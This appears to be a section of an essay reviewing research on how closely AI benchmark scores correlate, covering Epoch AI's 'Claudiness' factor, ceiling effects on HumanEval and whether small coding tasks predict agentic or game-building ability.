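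In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance in data from an index of 39 benchmarks. The twelve benchmarks with the most weight include at least three on coding (Aider polyglot, SWE-bench Verified and GSO-Bench) and Balrog, in which models play games. Epoch AI filled in missing scores using similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

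Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used only the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve of his benchmarks, to avoid filling in missing scores. The benchmarks include Terminal-Bench, in which agents work by typing commands, a test of scientific coding, and two successors to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in scores. The average of a model's other eleven scores predicted 77% of the variance in its results on four benchmarks of professional or agentic work.

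These percentages depend on what the analysis compares. *BenchScope* (2026) compares tasks within a single benchmark rather than whole benchmarks. It finds that the first component explains 50.5% of the variance in SWE-bench Verified but only 16.5% in BigCodeBench, a collection of function-writing tasks. A model's total score on a set of small tasks can therefore hide many separate strengths and weaknesses.

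A strong common component still supports the use of cheap tests, but much of it may come from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI reports a typical rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, almost as high for different kinds of benchmark as for similar ones. A correlation of that size usually means that about three in four pairs of models are in the same order on both benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. A model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on nearly any test, which doesn't help someone choosing between two models released this autumn. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the dominant factor.

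Interactive tasks also differ from the general pattern. Epoch AI found a weaker second component, on the edge of statistical significance, on which models score high if they are good at operating computers and playing the factory-building game Factorio but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Older Claude models scored highest on it, which is why it is called "Claudiness". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, describes each model's ability with one number but acknowledges that two models can rank in a different order from one subject to another.

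None of the benchmarks named in these analyses requires a model to build a complete game or a set of connected services. The tasks of playing Factorio and answering an airline's customers require a model to use software that already works. The common component in the scores makes it likely that models that do well on these benchmarks will also be better at building whole systems, but it doesn't measure how much better.

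### Why correlation fades near 100%

A benchmark can rank models only if their scores differ by more than chance. The leading models score above 95% on HumanEval, so each fails at most eight problems, and some of those failures may come from faulty tests.

Part of each score is luck, including which problems the benchmark happens to contain. Let V be the variance of the models' true pass rates and N the variance caused by luck. If the other benchmark has no luck in its scores, the correlation an evaluator can expect to see is:

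```
observed correlation = true correlation × √(V / (V + N))
```

Suppose the true correlation between function-writing and game-building is 0.9. If the models average 70% on 164 problems and their true pass rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, chance variation in each score has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, and the observed correlation is about 0.85. If every model then improves until the average is 96% and the standard deviation of their true pass rates is only one point, chance variation has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the observed correlation falls to about 0.5. It falls because the test no longer measures differences in function-writing skill well, even though the two skills are as closely related as before.

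Yu, Bukharin and colleagues compared the scores of ten base models on small coding tasks with the SWE-bench Verified scores of the fully trained versions. The rank correlation was −0.39 for HumanEval and 0.09 for the similar MBPP, but with ten models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. They offer bunched scores as one explanation for the result. *APTBench* (2025) also found mostly weak, often negative correlations between agent benchmarks and a group of general benchmarks that included EvalPlus, the stricter version of HumanEval.

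Bunched scores can't be the whole explanation, though. The ten models' scores on RepoBench, which tests code completion using other files in a repository, ranged from 73.2% to 82.8%. That is narrower than their MBPP range of 67.2% to 86.0%, yet the RepoBench scores had a correlation of 0.83 with SWE-bench Verified. The skill a small task tests seems to matter, as well as the spread of scores. Each company's later training also affects the comparison, so these correlations don't show how well a finished model's HumanEval score predicts its SWE-bench score.

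Small tasks can probably separate strong models from weak ones if they are hard enough to spread the scores out. The evidence doesn't support using them to choose between the top models. There may be no single correct order to predict, since CEGame-Bench ranked the same systems differently on different game engines.

### Does a gain carry over?

A correlation between two scores across models is weak evidence that training a model on one task will improve it on the other. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs everything, so improving it improves every kind of work. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. In the deep world, training a model on short functions would also help it build games, but in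 the contingent world it might not.

Epoch AI sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and that did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But coding a function is much more like coding a game than either is like mathematics, so more of a gain in one might carry over to the other.

The nearest direct evidence comes from swapping the model inside a coding agent. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared changes in scores on seven benchmarks with changes in people's ratings of the agent on matching kinds of work. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, the correlation was 0.66, so ratings tended to improve more where benchmark scores did. Between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, it was −0.11. Seven benchmarks are too few for either number to be reliable, and they test agents on software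 engineering, not isolated functions. METR's statistically weak finding about merge rates also suggests that gains carry over only partly.

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a model further on small coding tasks and then counts how many more games or connected services it can complete. Nor does anyone seem to have tested a large group of models from the same few months on both fresh, difficult functions and whole games, with the same scaffold throughout. Such a test would show whether small tasks can rank current models, but only the training experiment could show whether improving a model's score on functions also improves the games it writes.
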